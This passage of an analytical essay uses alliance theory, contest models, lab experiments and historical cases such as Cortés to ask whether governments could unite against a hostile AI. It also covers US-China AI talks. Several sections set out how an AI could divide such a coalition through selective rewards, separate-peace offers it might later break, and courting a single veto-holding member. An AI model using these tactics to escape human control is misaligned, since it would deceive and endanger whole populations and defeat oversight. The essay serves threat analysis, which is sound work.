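One objection to these comparisons is that conquered people did not lose everything. Greek cities on the eastern shore of the Aegean paid tribute under Persian rule but kept much of their local government. Qin abolished the six kingdoms, but most of their people became its subjects, and rebels revived the old kingdoms' names within fifteen years. An AI that killed everyone, or took control permanently, would leave no local self-government and no chance of a later revolt. No past case matches that, so partners facing such an AI might unite where earlier ones failed to.

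In a simple model, a government that surrenders keeps a share s of what it values. A government that fights keeps everything if it wins and nothing if it loses, so on average it keeps a share p, equal to its chance of winning. It should fight if p is greater than s. A Greek city that expected to keep 60% of what it valued under Persian rule would need a better than 60% chance of victory to justify fighting. If surrender leaves nothing, s is zero and any chance of winning justifies fighting.

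But a government acts on what it believes. Suppose it thinks surrendering to the AI has a probability q of leading to destruction, and would otherwise let it keep 80% of what it values. Surrender is then worth 0.8 × (1 − q).

| Believed probability that surrender means destruction | Chance of victory needed to make fighting worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 30% | 56% |
| 60% | 32% |
| 90% | 8% |

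If the chance of victory is 40%, a government that puts the danger at 60% should fight, and one that puts it at 30% should give in. They can disagree even if the danger is in fact certain for both. An AI would obviously benefit from keeping the second government's estimate low, and the king of Qi's estate suggests how little that can take.

The Chinese case also weakens the objection. Kings and ministers decided whether to resist Qin, and a king who lost could expect to lose his throne, his country and possibly his life. Rulers therefore stood to lose almost everything, even though most of their subjects survived. The rulers still attacked each other and waited for others to fight. The ministers may have had less to lose, since a few could hope for Qin's gold.

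If governments believed that a threat endangered them all, they would therefore lose one important reason for disunity, the hope of an acceptable life under the victor. They could still fear each other, and each could still hope that others would do the fighting. The model doesn't account for that hope because it includes only fighting and surrender, not letting someone else win the war.

### Do governments see AI as a shared threat?

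China and the United States matter most here, and they have begun to talk. In 2024 President Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must stay in control of decisions to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed. In May 2026 Xi and President Trump agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would aim in particular "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". The common enemy he described was people who might misuse AI.

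The first discussion took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). By then the agenda was wider. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that, before Xi's visit to Washington later that month, Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks including uncontrolled behaviour by AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

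On 25 September the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the same technology, so the name doesn't mean that both governments fear a superintelligence. The Chinese government's text calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both texts say the purpose is to exchange views on "risks and benefits", and neither mentions human survival.

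The announcement also left most practical questions open. Arab48 noted that it did not say which agencies would run the channel or which incidents they should report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system that makes AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other about it. He suggested that an agent breaking into websites in either country would likely trigger a report. The attack on Hugging Face was an incident of this kind, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

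In November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue had begun, and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He said they were still establishing the direct channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that he also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI, and that they would take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, where Trump was due to meet Xi for the third time that year.

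None of this required either government to give up anything it wanted. Before the September summit, Trump opposed new rules that might slow the development of AI, although he said American authorities could step in if necessary. He has also made clear that he does not want to share the American lead with China. Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, argued that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. He thought the summit's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

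Two governments may hold talks about AI even if neither expects an AI to take over. They might want to avoid an accidental war, keep dangerous tools away from criminals or learn what the other side is building. Stronger evidence that they see a shared threat to their survival would be a sacrifice that makes sense only if the shared enemy is more dangerous than the rival. Athens made such a sacrifice when it gave up command of a fleet in which nearly half the ships were its own. Today's equivalent might be a country limiting its most capable models and letting the rival's inspectors check that it complies.

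The lack of such a sacrifice doesn't prove that leaders are unconcerned. Each might greatly fear AI and still refuse to slow down first because they expect the other to race ahead. Their views could also change quickly after a serious incident. Athens and Aegina were enemies until the year before they fought side by side at Salamis.

The incident channel could still help a future coalition. If an American model attacked a Chinese hospital, a quick message from Washington might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. That would reduce the two governments' fear of each other, even if they still disagreed about how dangerous AI was. But Beijing might doubt the message, because a government that had ordered the attack would have strong reason to send the same one.

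## Would a threat to everyone's survival reduce free-riding?

A government that expects the AI to destroy it has little reason to surrender, but it can still hope that its partners will do most of the fighting. If they win, everyone survives, including those who contributed almost nothing. This remains true even though the threat makes victory worth more to each partner. Whether the threat ends free-riding depends on how much one partner's effort improves the chance of winning and how sure that partner is that the danger is real.

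### Why allies hold back

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) gave the standard explanation of free-riding in alliances. It treats an alliance's protection as a public good, which means that it is hard to withhold from members who don't pay and that protecting one more member takes little away from the others. Each country adds to its forces until another unit would cost more than it is worth to that country alone. Because each country ignores the benefit to its allies, the alliance ends up with smaller forces than its members would choose together.

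In their example, Big Atlantis would keep ten divisions on its own and Little Atlantis would keep four. Once they ally, Big Atlantis's ten divisions give Little Atlantis more protection than it would buy for itself, so it disbands its four. Big Atlantis still wants ten and pays for them all. In practice, a small ally usually keeps some forces, because free protection leaves it with extra money and it spends part of that on defence. But it still pays less than a proportionate share.

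Olson and Zeckhauser found that NATO members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their national product on defence in 1964. Across 14 members, the rank correlation was 0.49 (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). The United States spent 9.0% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Portugal was an exception, with the second-smallest economy but the second-highest share, 7.7%. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, so part of its army served Portugal's own purposes.

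According to studies reviewed in Boudreau and Sanders's *Tullock contest alliances with proportional prize-sharing agreements*, the pattern disappeared after 1967, when NATO began planning to meet a limited attack with conventional forces, and returned from 2004. American nuclear weapons had protected every member, while conventional forces benefited the country that paid for them more than its allies. By the same logic, a government would have a stronger incentive to protect its own power grid from a hostile AI than to help shut down the AI's data centres abroad.

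Peacetime budgets may be a poor guide to effort in a war. In *A Quantitative Bargaining Theory of War*, Kenkel and Ramsay (2016) modelled disputes in which one side makes an offer and the other either accepts it or goes to war, in which case each state chooses its own effort. Their later article, *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions*, uses a similar model to simulate what would have happened if the United States had entered the world wars earlier and its allies could have reduced their efforts in response. The method can measure how much free-riding would matter, but it cannot independently confirm that free-riding happened because it assumes that states chose their efforts as the model predicts.

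Olson and Zeckhauser expected allies to free-ride less in an all-out war. A country in great danger may want so much defence that it doesn't cut its own effort when its allies increase theirs. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while the United States was mobilising. They thought allies would share the burden more evenly in such a war, but that their total effort would still be too small, because each country would consider only its own benefit.

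*Burden Sharing in Alliances*, a set of slides from the University of Warwick, describes a two-country game in which defending a region costs C and gives each country a benefit of B. If both defend it, they split the cost. When B is less than C but more than half of it, each country does better by staying at home whatever the other does, so neither defends the region, even though both would gain from defending it together. When B is greater than C, a country that expects the other to stay at home will defend the region alone, though it would still prefer the other to do it. Raising the stakes therefore gives some member of an alliance a reason to fight, but not necessarily every member.

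### Ten partners against one AI

A contest model can quantify this. Let X be the partners' total effort and Y the AI's, and let the humans' chance of winning be their share of all the effort, X/(X + Y). Ten partners each value survival at 1, and the AI values victory at 10, so the two sides have the same total at stake. Each unit of effort lowers the payoff of whoever makes it by 1.

Extra human effort raises the humans' chance at a rate of Y/(X + Y)² per unit. If the humans act as one, they count the benefit to all ten partners, so they add effort until 10Y/(X + Y)² = 1. The AI adds effort until 10X/(X + Y)² = 1. Both conditions hold only if X and Y are each 2.5 units, which gives each side a 50% chance.

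A partner that acts separately counts only its own survival, so it stops adding effort when Y/(X + Y)² = 1. The AI's condition stays the same. Together, the two conditions imply that Y is ten times X, which leaves the humans with a chance of 1 in 11, or 9%. The ten partners contribute about 0.08 units in total, compared with 2.5 if they all acted as one. Each partner also does worse by its own standards, because its expected payoff after subtracting its effort is 0.08 instead of 0.25.

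A hundred partners who each value survival at 1 would still have only a 9% chance, because adding partners doesn't raise what any one of them has at stake. If one of the ten valued survival at 2, it would contribute all the effort, as Big Atlantis does. It would keep adding effort until another unit brought it no net gain. The others value survival half as much, so contributing another unit would leave them worse off. The humans' chance would then be 1 in 6.

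These results are so extreme partly because the tenth unit of effort costs no more than the first. Bloch (2010), in *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*, set out a more general model in which each extra unit can cost more than the last. Suppose that x units of effort cost x²/2, both for a partner and for the AI. The marginal cost of effort is then x, which is X/10 for each of the ten partners if they contribute equally, and Y for the AI.

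If the humans act as one, their condition is 10Y/(X + Y)² = X/10, and the AI's is 10X/(X + Y)² = Y. Dividing the first by the second gives X² = 10Y², so human effort (X) is about 3.2 times the AI's (Y), and the humans win 76% of the time. If the partners act separately, the left side of their condition shrinks to Y/(X + Y)², the two sides' efforts are equal, and the humans' chance of winning falls to 50%.

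| Cost of effort | Chance if humans act as one | Chance if partners act separately |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50% | 9% |
| Quadratic, AI bears its cost as a single unit | 76% | 50% |
| Quadratic, AI spreads its effort over ten copies | 50% | 24% |

The middle row gives the humans an unfair advantage, because ten partners can share the work so that none reaches the levels of effort where costs are high, while the AI has to do everything itself. An AI that can copy itself could spread its work in the same way, so the bottom row is the fairer comparison. In that row, separate decisions cut the humans' chance by about half, which is a large loss but much smaller than the loss with constant costs.

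### When everyone is already giving everything

The analysis so far assumes that a partner can always contribute more, but in a desperate war it may run out of resources. Suppose that each of the ten partners has one unit to contribute, the AI commits ten, and each unit of effort again lowers the contributor's payoff by 1.

If all the partners give everything, effort is 10 against 10. At that point extra effort raises the chance of winning at a rate of 10/20², or 2.5 percentage points per unit. A partner that values survival at v therefore gains v/40 per unit, and it gives everything if v is 40 or more. It does so even if it expects the others to hold back, because its effort makes a bigger difference when they give less. Free-riding then disappears because no partner can gain by withholding effort, though each might still wish that others would supply it.

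A value of 40 means that survival is worth 40 times as much as everything the partner can contribute. That seems high for a border province but not for a country's existence. The AI must also value victory more to commit its ten units. If it still valued victory at only 10, a fight against ten human units would not be worth starting.

The partners must also believe the threat is real. A partner that values survival at 100 but thinks the threat has only a 30% chance of being real will act as though its stake were 30. The table below assumes that all ten partners value survival at 100 and give the threat the same probability of being real.

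| Believed probability that the threat is real | Stake each partner acts on | Total human effort | Chance of winning if it is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 20% | 20 | 4.1 | 29% |
| 30% | 30 | 7.3 | 42% |
| 40% or more | 40 or more | 10 | 50% |

When all the partners put the danger at 30%, they withhold about a quarter of what they have. If only one puts it at 30% and the other nine are convinced of the danger, that one contributes nothing, because with nine units already committed, each extra unit is worth only about 0.83 to it. The humans' chance drops slightly, to 47%, but convincing most of the partners has made it easier for the last one to hold back.

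*Collective Deterrence* (Wolford, Landry and Galambos 2026) models a similar problem, in which one great power and several partners defend the status quo against a potential challenger, and no defender knows how costly the others would find a war. When the great power has more to gain from fighting, deterrence is more likely to succeed, but the partners also free-ride more. If Washington became convinced that an AI threatened its existence, smaller governments that doubted the threat might leave more of the work to the United States. Deterrence also requires an opponent that would rather avoid a war it expects to lose, which may not be true of every AI.

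The stake of 40 depends on the two sides being evenly matched. If the AI has one unit and the humans have ten, a partner needs a stake of 121 before it gives everything. If the AI has 90 units and the humans still have ten, the partner needs a stake of 111. One partner's effort matters most in a close contest and least when its side is far ahead or far behind. Free-riding is therefore tempting early on, when humans still have a large lead and could stop the AI with the least effort.

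The calculation subtracts a partner's effort from its payoff whether it wins or loses. But if defeat means destruction, the partner also loses whatever it saved by holding back. Subtracting effort only after a victory lowers the required stake from 40 to 21. A threat of destruction therefore weakens free-riding both by making victory worth more and by making saved resources worth less.

Cooperation can be more fragile under a contest success function that squares both sides' efforts. A partner then needs a stake of only about 20 to join nine others who have committed everything, but about 101 to fight alone, because one unit of effort against ten has almost no chance of winning. With a stake of 40, either everyone fights or nobody does, and both outcomes are stable. In that case, the partners need confidence that the others will fight more than they need a stronger motive.

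Another assumption of the model is that one partner's effort can replace another's. Konishi and Pan (2019), in *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests*, considered allies whose efforts work better in combination, which can make an alliance worthwhile despite free-riding. A country that makes chips, one that runs undersea cables and one that has an air force might be allies of this kind. In the extreme case, such as shutting down every data centre the AI can use, the job fails unless every partner does its part. A partner that believes in the threat then has no incentive to shirk, but a single partner that doesn't believe in it can make the effort fail.

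### Groups that lose their money together

Experiments can test whether people contribute more when they all stand to lose. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski et al., 2008) describes one in which students played in groups of six, each starting with €40. In each of ten rounds, they could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group collected at least €120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they risked losing it all.

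| Risk of losing everything if the group misses the target | Groups that reached the target | Left per person if everyone pays €20 | Expected amount if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

Greater danger clearly helped, but it was not enough to make every group coordinate. Half the groups missed the target even at a 90% risk, when paying a fair share left people with five times as much as they could expect if nobody paid. Most of the groups that failed came close. Their members seem to have wanted to reach the target, but some waited too long for others to make up the difference.

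These students at least knew how much they had to collect. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when groups are unsure of the amount. Groups of ten could discuss a target and make pledges, and then had to contribute enough to avoid a disaster. When they knew the threshold was 150, most groups avoided the disaster. When it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, contributions collapsed and disaster was almost certain. Uncertainty about how much they would lose in a disaster made little difference.

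The reason is similar to the one in the contest model. If a group knows the threshold and is one unit short, the last unit saves everyone. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, each additional unit in that range reduces the risk by only one percentage point. A person who cares only about their own money will pay for that unit only if they could lose more than 100 times what it costs. In a 2014 follow-up study, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range. Groups cooperated much better when the range was narrow, and a fairly small increase in uncertainty could end the cooperation.

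A coalition against an AI would probably be in the worse of these positions, because it wouldn't know how many data centres it had to shut down or how few escaped copies the AI would need to recover. Its members might find it much easier to fairly share a well-defined job, such as cutting off one known group of computers, than an open-ended promise to fight until the AI was no longer dangerous.

The experiments put at most a few tens of euros at risk, so we can't use the success rates to predict what governments would do. Unlike the students, governments could threaten each other, trade favours and send inspectors, and they would have to justify the cost to voters or other powerful people at home. The effect of an uncertain threshold is more likely to carry over than any particular number, because it follows from how little each contribution reduces the risk.

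### Partners who expect to fight each other later

Partners may also expect to fight each other after victory. According to *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, in 12 of the 26 coalitions that have won wars since 1815, at least two members later went to war with each other. A government that expects this could save its strength for the later war or build up more strength now. Which is better depends largely on whether the resources it commits against the common enemy will still be useful afterwards.

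In one version of Bloch's model, the winners fight over the prize in a second contest instead of sharing it peacefully, and the effort that won the first contest gives them no advantage. Ten partners who would each get 1 from sharing a prize of 10 can then expect only 10/10², or 0.1, each after subtracting the effort they spend on the second contest. With constant costs, this lowers their chance of beating the AI from 9% to 1%. This version exaggerates the problem when the stake is survival, because one partner's survival doesn't have to come at another's expense, whereas any territory, factories or computing power it takes are lost to the others.

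Niou and Zeigler, in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, reached the opposite conclusion by assuming that armies stay useful. In their model, two allies face an outsider, and each of the three divides its resources between arms and production. If the allies win, they split the resources the outsider did not spend on arms according to their military contributions. If the alliance breaks up, all three fight each other. An ally's arms therefore help against the common enemy, earn it a larger share of the spoils, and protect it from its partner.

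The figures below follow from their formulas when all three have equal resources.

| Probability that the alliance breaks up | Resources each ally puts into arms | Allies' share of all arms | Chance that the alliance holds and wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 44% | 44% |
| 25% | 38% | 50% | 38% |
| 50% | 46% | 56% | 28% |

Niou and Zeigler treated the allies' share of all arms as their chance of success, and concluded that rivalry between allies always raises it. But rivalry also makes the alliance break up more often, so the chance that the allies stay together and win falls. In the model, a break-up doesn't improve the outsider's chance of winning, which equals its share of all arms whether or not its two opponents are fighting each other. A real enemy would surely benefit if its opponents fought each other, and an AI could try to start the quarrel itself.

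Rivalry can also shift the burden onto weaker partners. In one of their examples, the stronger ally has 46% of all resources, the weaker has 29%, and the chance of a break-up is one half. The weaker ally puts 45% of its resources into arms and the stronger 35%, because the weaker has more to fear from its partner. Olson and Zeckhauser had noticed a milder version of this effect. They thought allies who distrusted each other might keep larger forces but would coordinate them less well.

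Changxia Ke, Kai Konrad and Florian Morath have studied such alliances in the laboratory. In *Brothers in Arms* (2013), they found much less free-riding than standard theory predicts, and players who knew they would later have to fight over the prize still made a considerable effort against the outsider. Their solidarity tended to disappear once they had won. In *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, allies who had won could either split the prize or fight over it. They fought more often when the peaceful split was unequal, and alliances that expected such a fight did worse against the outsider. Non-binding promises not to attack each other did not make peace more likely.

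The two experiments don't show a simple effect of rivalry on effort. People may work hard beside a future rival out of loyalty or because they want to win, but an unfair division of the prize can reduce their effort. Governments deciding how to share captured computing power would have good reason to agree on the division, and on a way to enforce it, before the fighting ended.

Some contributions against an AI would also strengthen a country against its human rivals, while others would weaken it. Secure networks or a larger air force would still be useful later, but a country that shuts down its own advanced AI systems gives up an advantage it may want back. Countries that expect future rivalry could therefore spend more on weapons and be less willing to shut down their AI systems, even though shutdowns would do more to contain the AI. They could even build more powerful AI systems and describe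 them as a contribution to the common defence.

### Before the war and during it

Governments would be most likely to make a full effort late, once an AI was openly attacking everyone. By then few would still doubt the danger, and they would have little time to acquire more than they already had. If the two sides were also fairly evenly matched, each government could see that its own contribution mattered. Free-riding might then almost disappear, even among governments that disliked each other.

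Before that point, the partners can still increase their resources by training more soldiers, building more factories and developing better defences. If the AI stays at ten units, the ten partners who each value survival at 40 would together want about 53 units, which would give them an 84% chance of winning. Acting separately, none of them would add to the total once it reached ten. They would give everything they had when the war came, but they would have prepared far too little for it. This is Olson and Zeckhauser's problem of a total that is too small, and a threat to everyone's survival does not remove it.

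They proposed that allies share the cost of each extra unit in proportion to how much each benefits from it. In the first contest above, if each of the ten partners paid a tenth of the cost of any extra unit, each would want the same total effort as a single human government would. The chance of winning would rise from 9% to 50%, even if the partners were as selfish as before. Boudreau and Sanders found that dividing the prize according to contributions can also solve the problem. Partners can't divide survival this way, but they could agree to divide influence over what comes afterwards.

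Such agreements need a penalty for partners that break them. Abandoning a free-rider to the enemy is one of the strongest, but a coalition can't easily threaten to do that when all its members face the same enemy. As Olson and Zeckhauser pointed out, an ally's fall strengthens the enemy and hurts everyone who is left. An AI that captured an abandoned country's data centres would be harder to beat, so the free-rider would have good reason to think its partners were bluffing. Its partners would have to use penalties that leave it able to fight, such as fines, trade restrictions or a smaller role in the post-war settlement.

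Other governments would also have to notice that a country was holding back. They can count the divisions it sends to the front, or at least photograph them from space. It is much harder to tell whether its best programmers are working on the common defence, or whether a laboratory that promised to stop training a model has stopped.

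## Could the AI split the human coalition?

A partner that makes a separate peace, leaving the war while the others fight on, can do more damage than one that stays in the war but holds back its troops. Soviet Russia made a separate peace in March 1918, and later that month Germany used divisions it no longer needed in the east for an offensive against France and Britain.

### Who leaves, and when

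Alex Weisiger's *Exiting the Coalition* (2016) examines all the states that fought in coalitions between 1816 and 2003. Weisiger argued that events on the battlefield heavily influence whether a state deserts its partners, whereas the best-known arguments about why alliances break up concern peacetime. He found that states were more likely to leave when they fought separately from their partners and when the war was going badly.

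Concessions are more likely to persuade a state to leave a coalition if it has its own front. Its army can stop fighting without opening a gap in a partner's line, and the enemy can make peace with it while continuing the war elsewhere. Russia fits this pattern. In World War I, it fought Germany in the east while France and Britain fought in the west. But separate fronts may not fully explain why states that have them leave more often, because partners that distrust each other may prefer to fight apart and might have deserted each other anyway.

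A war against an AI could consist almost entirely of separate fronts. Each government would defend its own power grid, banks and networks, often against attacks that its partners couldn't see. The AI could stop attacking one country within seconds, and that government could check at once that the AI had kept the first part of a deal, but the AI could resume the attacks just as quickly.

France is a familiar example of Weisiger's second finding. It asked Germany for an armistice in June 1940, less than three months after promising Britain not to make a separate peace. A losing coalition can also collapse quickly. In the autumn of 1918, Bulgaria, the Ottoman Empire, Austria-Hungary and Germany signed armistices one after another in just over six weeks.

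Members of a losing coalition have to worry about each other as well as the enemy, because each has a reason to make a deal before the others do. The enemy will offer concessions to the first member to leave, since its exit weakens everyone who remains, but has little reason to offer the last member anything.

Suppose a coalition has a 60% chance of winning if all its members stay, and a 30% chance if one leaves. A partner would keep everything it values if the coalition wins, nothing if it loses, and 40% if it makes a separate peace. If r is the probability that somebody else leaves, staying is worth 0.6 − 0.3r, so the partner should leave only if r is above two-thirds. After a lost battle, the chances of winning might fall to 45% and 20%. Staying is then worth 0.45 − 0.25r, and the partner should leave if r is above one-fifth. All the members would still do better by staying together than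 by making peace, but a small doubt about one of them is now enough to make them leave one after another.

### How states divide their opponents

An enemy can try to start a run itself. States use wedge strategies to break up a hostile alliance or stop it from forming. In *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, Timothy Crawford (2011), a political scientist at Boston College, argued that the wedge strategies likely to matter most use "selective accommodation", meaning concessions and other rewards for some opponents but not others. A state that wants to expand can use these strategies to persuade possible opponents to leave the fighting to someone else, join the stronger side or stay out of sight.

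Crawford's *The Power to Divide* (2022) examines eight attempts from the two world wars.

| Years | Who tried it | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | Britain, France and Russia | Keep Turkey neutral | Failed |
| 1914–16 | Germany | Keep the United States neutral | Succeeded |
| 1915 | Britain, France and Russia | Bring Italy over to their side | Succeeded |
| 1915–16 | Germany | Detach Japan from its allies | Failed |
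| 1936–40 | Britain and France | Neutralise Italy | Failed |
| 1939 | Germany | Divide the Soviet Union from Britain and France | Succeeded |
| 1940–41 | Britain and the United States | Neutralise Spain | Succeeded |
| 1941 | Germany | Bring Turkey over to its side | Failed |

Four of the eight attempts in Crawford's book succeeded, but he chose the cases for comparison, so they don't show how often wedge strategies work in general. Japan was the only target already fighting on the other side when the attempt began, and Germany failed to detach it. The successes show that rewards can keep a state out of an opposing coalition, but they are weaker evidence that rewards can pull a partner out of one during a war. An AI might therefore gain most by making its offers before governments had agreed to act together.

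The rewards can change the course of a war. In another article, *Wedge Strategy, Balancing, and the Deviant Case of Spain, 1940–41*, Crawford concluded that Spain would not have acted as it did without the British strategy. Spain's dictator, Francisco Franco, had won the civil war partly thanks to German and Italian help, but Spain needed imported food and oil, which Britain's navy could block or let through.

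Crawford argues that a state trying to split an opposing coalition does best when its offers are credible, and that its own allies can make such offers harder. In 1915, for example, Italy wanted land that belonged to Austria-Hungary. Britain, France and Russia could promise that land freely, while Germany had to press Austria-Hungary, its own ally, to give it up. A unified AI would have no allies to consult and could offer any country its neighbour's territory.

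More recent attempts have mostly failed. *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (Lee, 2022) summarised a study by CNA, an American research organisation, of six Chinese and Russian attempts to pull countries away from the United States between 2013 and 2021. The only clear success was Russia's use of arms sales to divide Turkey from the rest of NATO. Rewards generally worked better than threats, which sometimes backfired. Chinese pressure, for instance, pushed Australia closer to the United States. All six attempts took place in peacetime, when the targets risked less by keeping their allies.

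Threats would probably be even riskier for an AI, because they would give doubting governments the evidence of danger they lacked. Rewards could look like ordinary business. For example, the AI might offer one country new medicines and another country a defence against the neighbour it fears most.

At the event Lee describes, Crawford used the term "reward power" for how well a divider can reward its target on the target's highest priorities, compared with what the other side can offer. It also matters whether the divider can deliver the reward without anyone else's consent and within a reasonable time. An AI that could design a better missile defence in a month would have a lot of reward power against a coalition whose members had to negotiate each reward.

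Crawford also asked how much a target's choice would affect the main contest, which he called the target's strategic weight. The size of a country's army can be a poor guide to this. The Netherlands has a small army, but the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. When an alliance needs every member's consent, as NATO does, an opponent can gain a great deal by winning over one weak member. A human coalition that required unanimity before shutting down data centres would be vulnerable in the same way.

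### Is a separate peace worth anything if the AI destroys everyone?

All these offers can work only if the target expects to survive. A government that knew the AI would destroy it regardless of any agreement would have no reason to sign one, so separate peace deals should no longer weaken the coalition.

A partner can leave the human coalition because it hopes the others will win without it. Suppose the AI has 40 units of strength, one partner has 20 and the other partners together have 40, and each side's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its strength. If everyone stays, the humans have 60 units against the AI's 40 and a 69% chance of winning.

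If the partner leaves, the others fight the AI with 40 units against 40, so they have a 50% chance of winning, which would also save the partner. If they lose, the AI takes over their resources and can attack the partner with 80 units against 20, which leaves the partner only a 6% chance of surviving. The partner therefore has about a 53% chance of surviving after it leaves, even if the AI is certain to break its promise.

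Leaving is clearly worse than staying here, but only because of the squaring in the formula. Without it, the partner has a 60% chance either way, and leaving also saves it the cost of the war. So a government might quit a war even against an AI that nobody can trust, for much the same reason that others free-ride. The friction would disappear only if the partners also believed the coalition could not win without them.

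### Promises from a side that is growing stronger

An AI that did not mean to destroy everyone would have trouble convincing its victims of that. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a side can't make a deal that others trust because it will later have a good reason to break it.

Suppose the AI promises the partner in the example half of what it values in return for staying out. The promise is useful to the AI while it is fighting the others at 40 against 40. After it has beaten them, it has 80 units and nothing more to gain from the partner's neutrality. It could demand almost everything, and the partner would have to accept or fight with a 6% chance of winning. If the AI had also doubled its strength by then, the chance would be about 1.5%. The partner should expect to get only what it will be able to defend at that point, which may have little to do with what the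 AI promises now.

The Soviet Union's deal with Germany in August 1939 shows both the risk and the benefit of making a separate deal. The two governments promised not to attack each other for ten years, but Germany invaded 22 months later. The Soviet Union still gained from the deal. It quickly took eastern Poland, occupied the Baltic states the following summer, and had time to build more tanks and aircraft. Extra time would help less against an AI whose strength grew faster than anyone else's.

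Several arrangements could make an AI's promise easier to believe:

- **Payment in advance.** The AI could hand over a vaccine or a weapon design before the partner does anything. The partner keeps the gift even if the AI later breaks its word, although it would have to check a weapon or a piece of software for hidden traps.
- **A hold over the AI.** The partner might keep physical control of power stations or chip factories that the AI needs. The hold lasts only until the AI has built its own.
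- **A reputation.** An AI that cheats the first country to make peace will find it harder to make deals with the next one. This gives it a reason to behave until only one opponent is left, and that opponent should know it.
- **Inspection.** The partner could examine the AI's parameters to learn what it wants. Researchers can't yet read a model's goals reliably this way, and a government might be inspecting one copy while others did as they liked.

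A government in a strong position should probably refuse if it has none of these protections. A desperate one may accept anyway, as the next table shows. The table uses the same formula and promise, and the partner has 20 units in both rows.

| AI's strength | Other partners' strength | Partner's chance if it stays | Chance if it leaves and the AI breaks its promise | Trust needed to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
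| 40 | 40 | 69% | 53% | 74% |
| 70 | 10 | 16% | 8% | 18% |

The last column gives the lowest probability of the AI keeping its word at which the partner does better by leaving. When the sides are fairly evenly matched, the partner should be about three-quarters sure before it leaves. When the coalition is near defeat, the partner can be right to leave even if it thinks the AI is probably lying, because fighting on offers so little. This fits Weisiger's finding about wars that go badly, even though the enemy in the example is much less trustworthy than most human ones.

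The people who sign a deal may also judge it differently from the people who have to live under it. A leader who expects to lose a war next month may value five more years in office, and an AI could promise safety to that leader's family while offering nothing to the country.

### Cortés and his allies

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) makes the best-known historical argument that a small newcomer could win by dividing its opponents. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, was responding to the idea that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over.

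Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million people, and many of its neighbours and subjects resented it. By the final attack on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so Spaniards made up at most just over 1% of his army. Some cities stayed loyal to the Aztecs, some tried to remain neutral, and some joined Cortés and later abandoned him. After the victory, the Spanish broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region.

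Francisco Pizarro invaded the larger Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He took the emperor hostage, later killed him, and allied with some Inca generals to capture the city of Cuzco. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, seized ports around the Indian Ocean with about a thousand European soldiers at a time and much local help. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

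Kokotajlo doubted that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment would have conquered Mexico. He thought that besides better technology, the invaders had more diplomatic and strategic skill, probably because they had learned from earlier conquests. An AI with a similar advantage could advise one group of humans in a war against another and end up ruling both, perhaps without needing armies of robots.

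Disease is the most common objection. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the Aztec emperor Cuitlahuac. After readers raised this, Kokotajlo added that such conquests might happen only "in times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew the caveat after reading three books on the subject, and in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion hadn't changed. The dates partly support him. The Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important allies, first joined him in 1519, before the epidemic, and no plague helped Afonso. But disease certainly made it easier for the Spanish to keep what they had taken, and an AI would need something else to weaken its opponents on that scale.

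The choice of cases is also open to question. Kokotajlo argued that the conquerors had few failures compared with their successes, but they did have some. Afonso failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the Spanish force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them are known to have survived.

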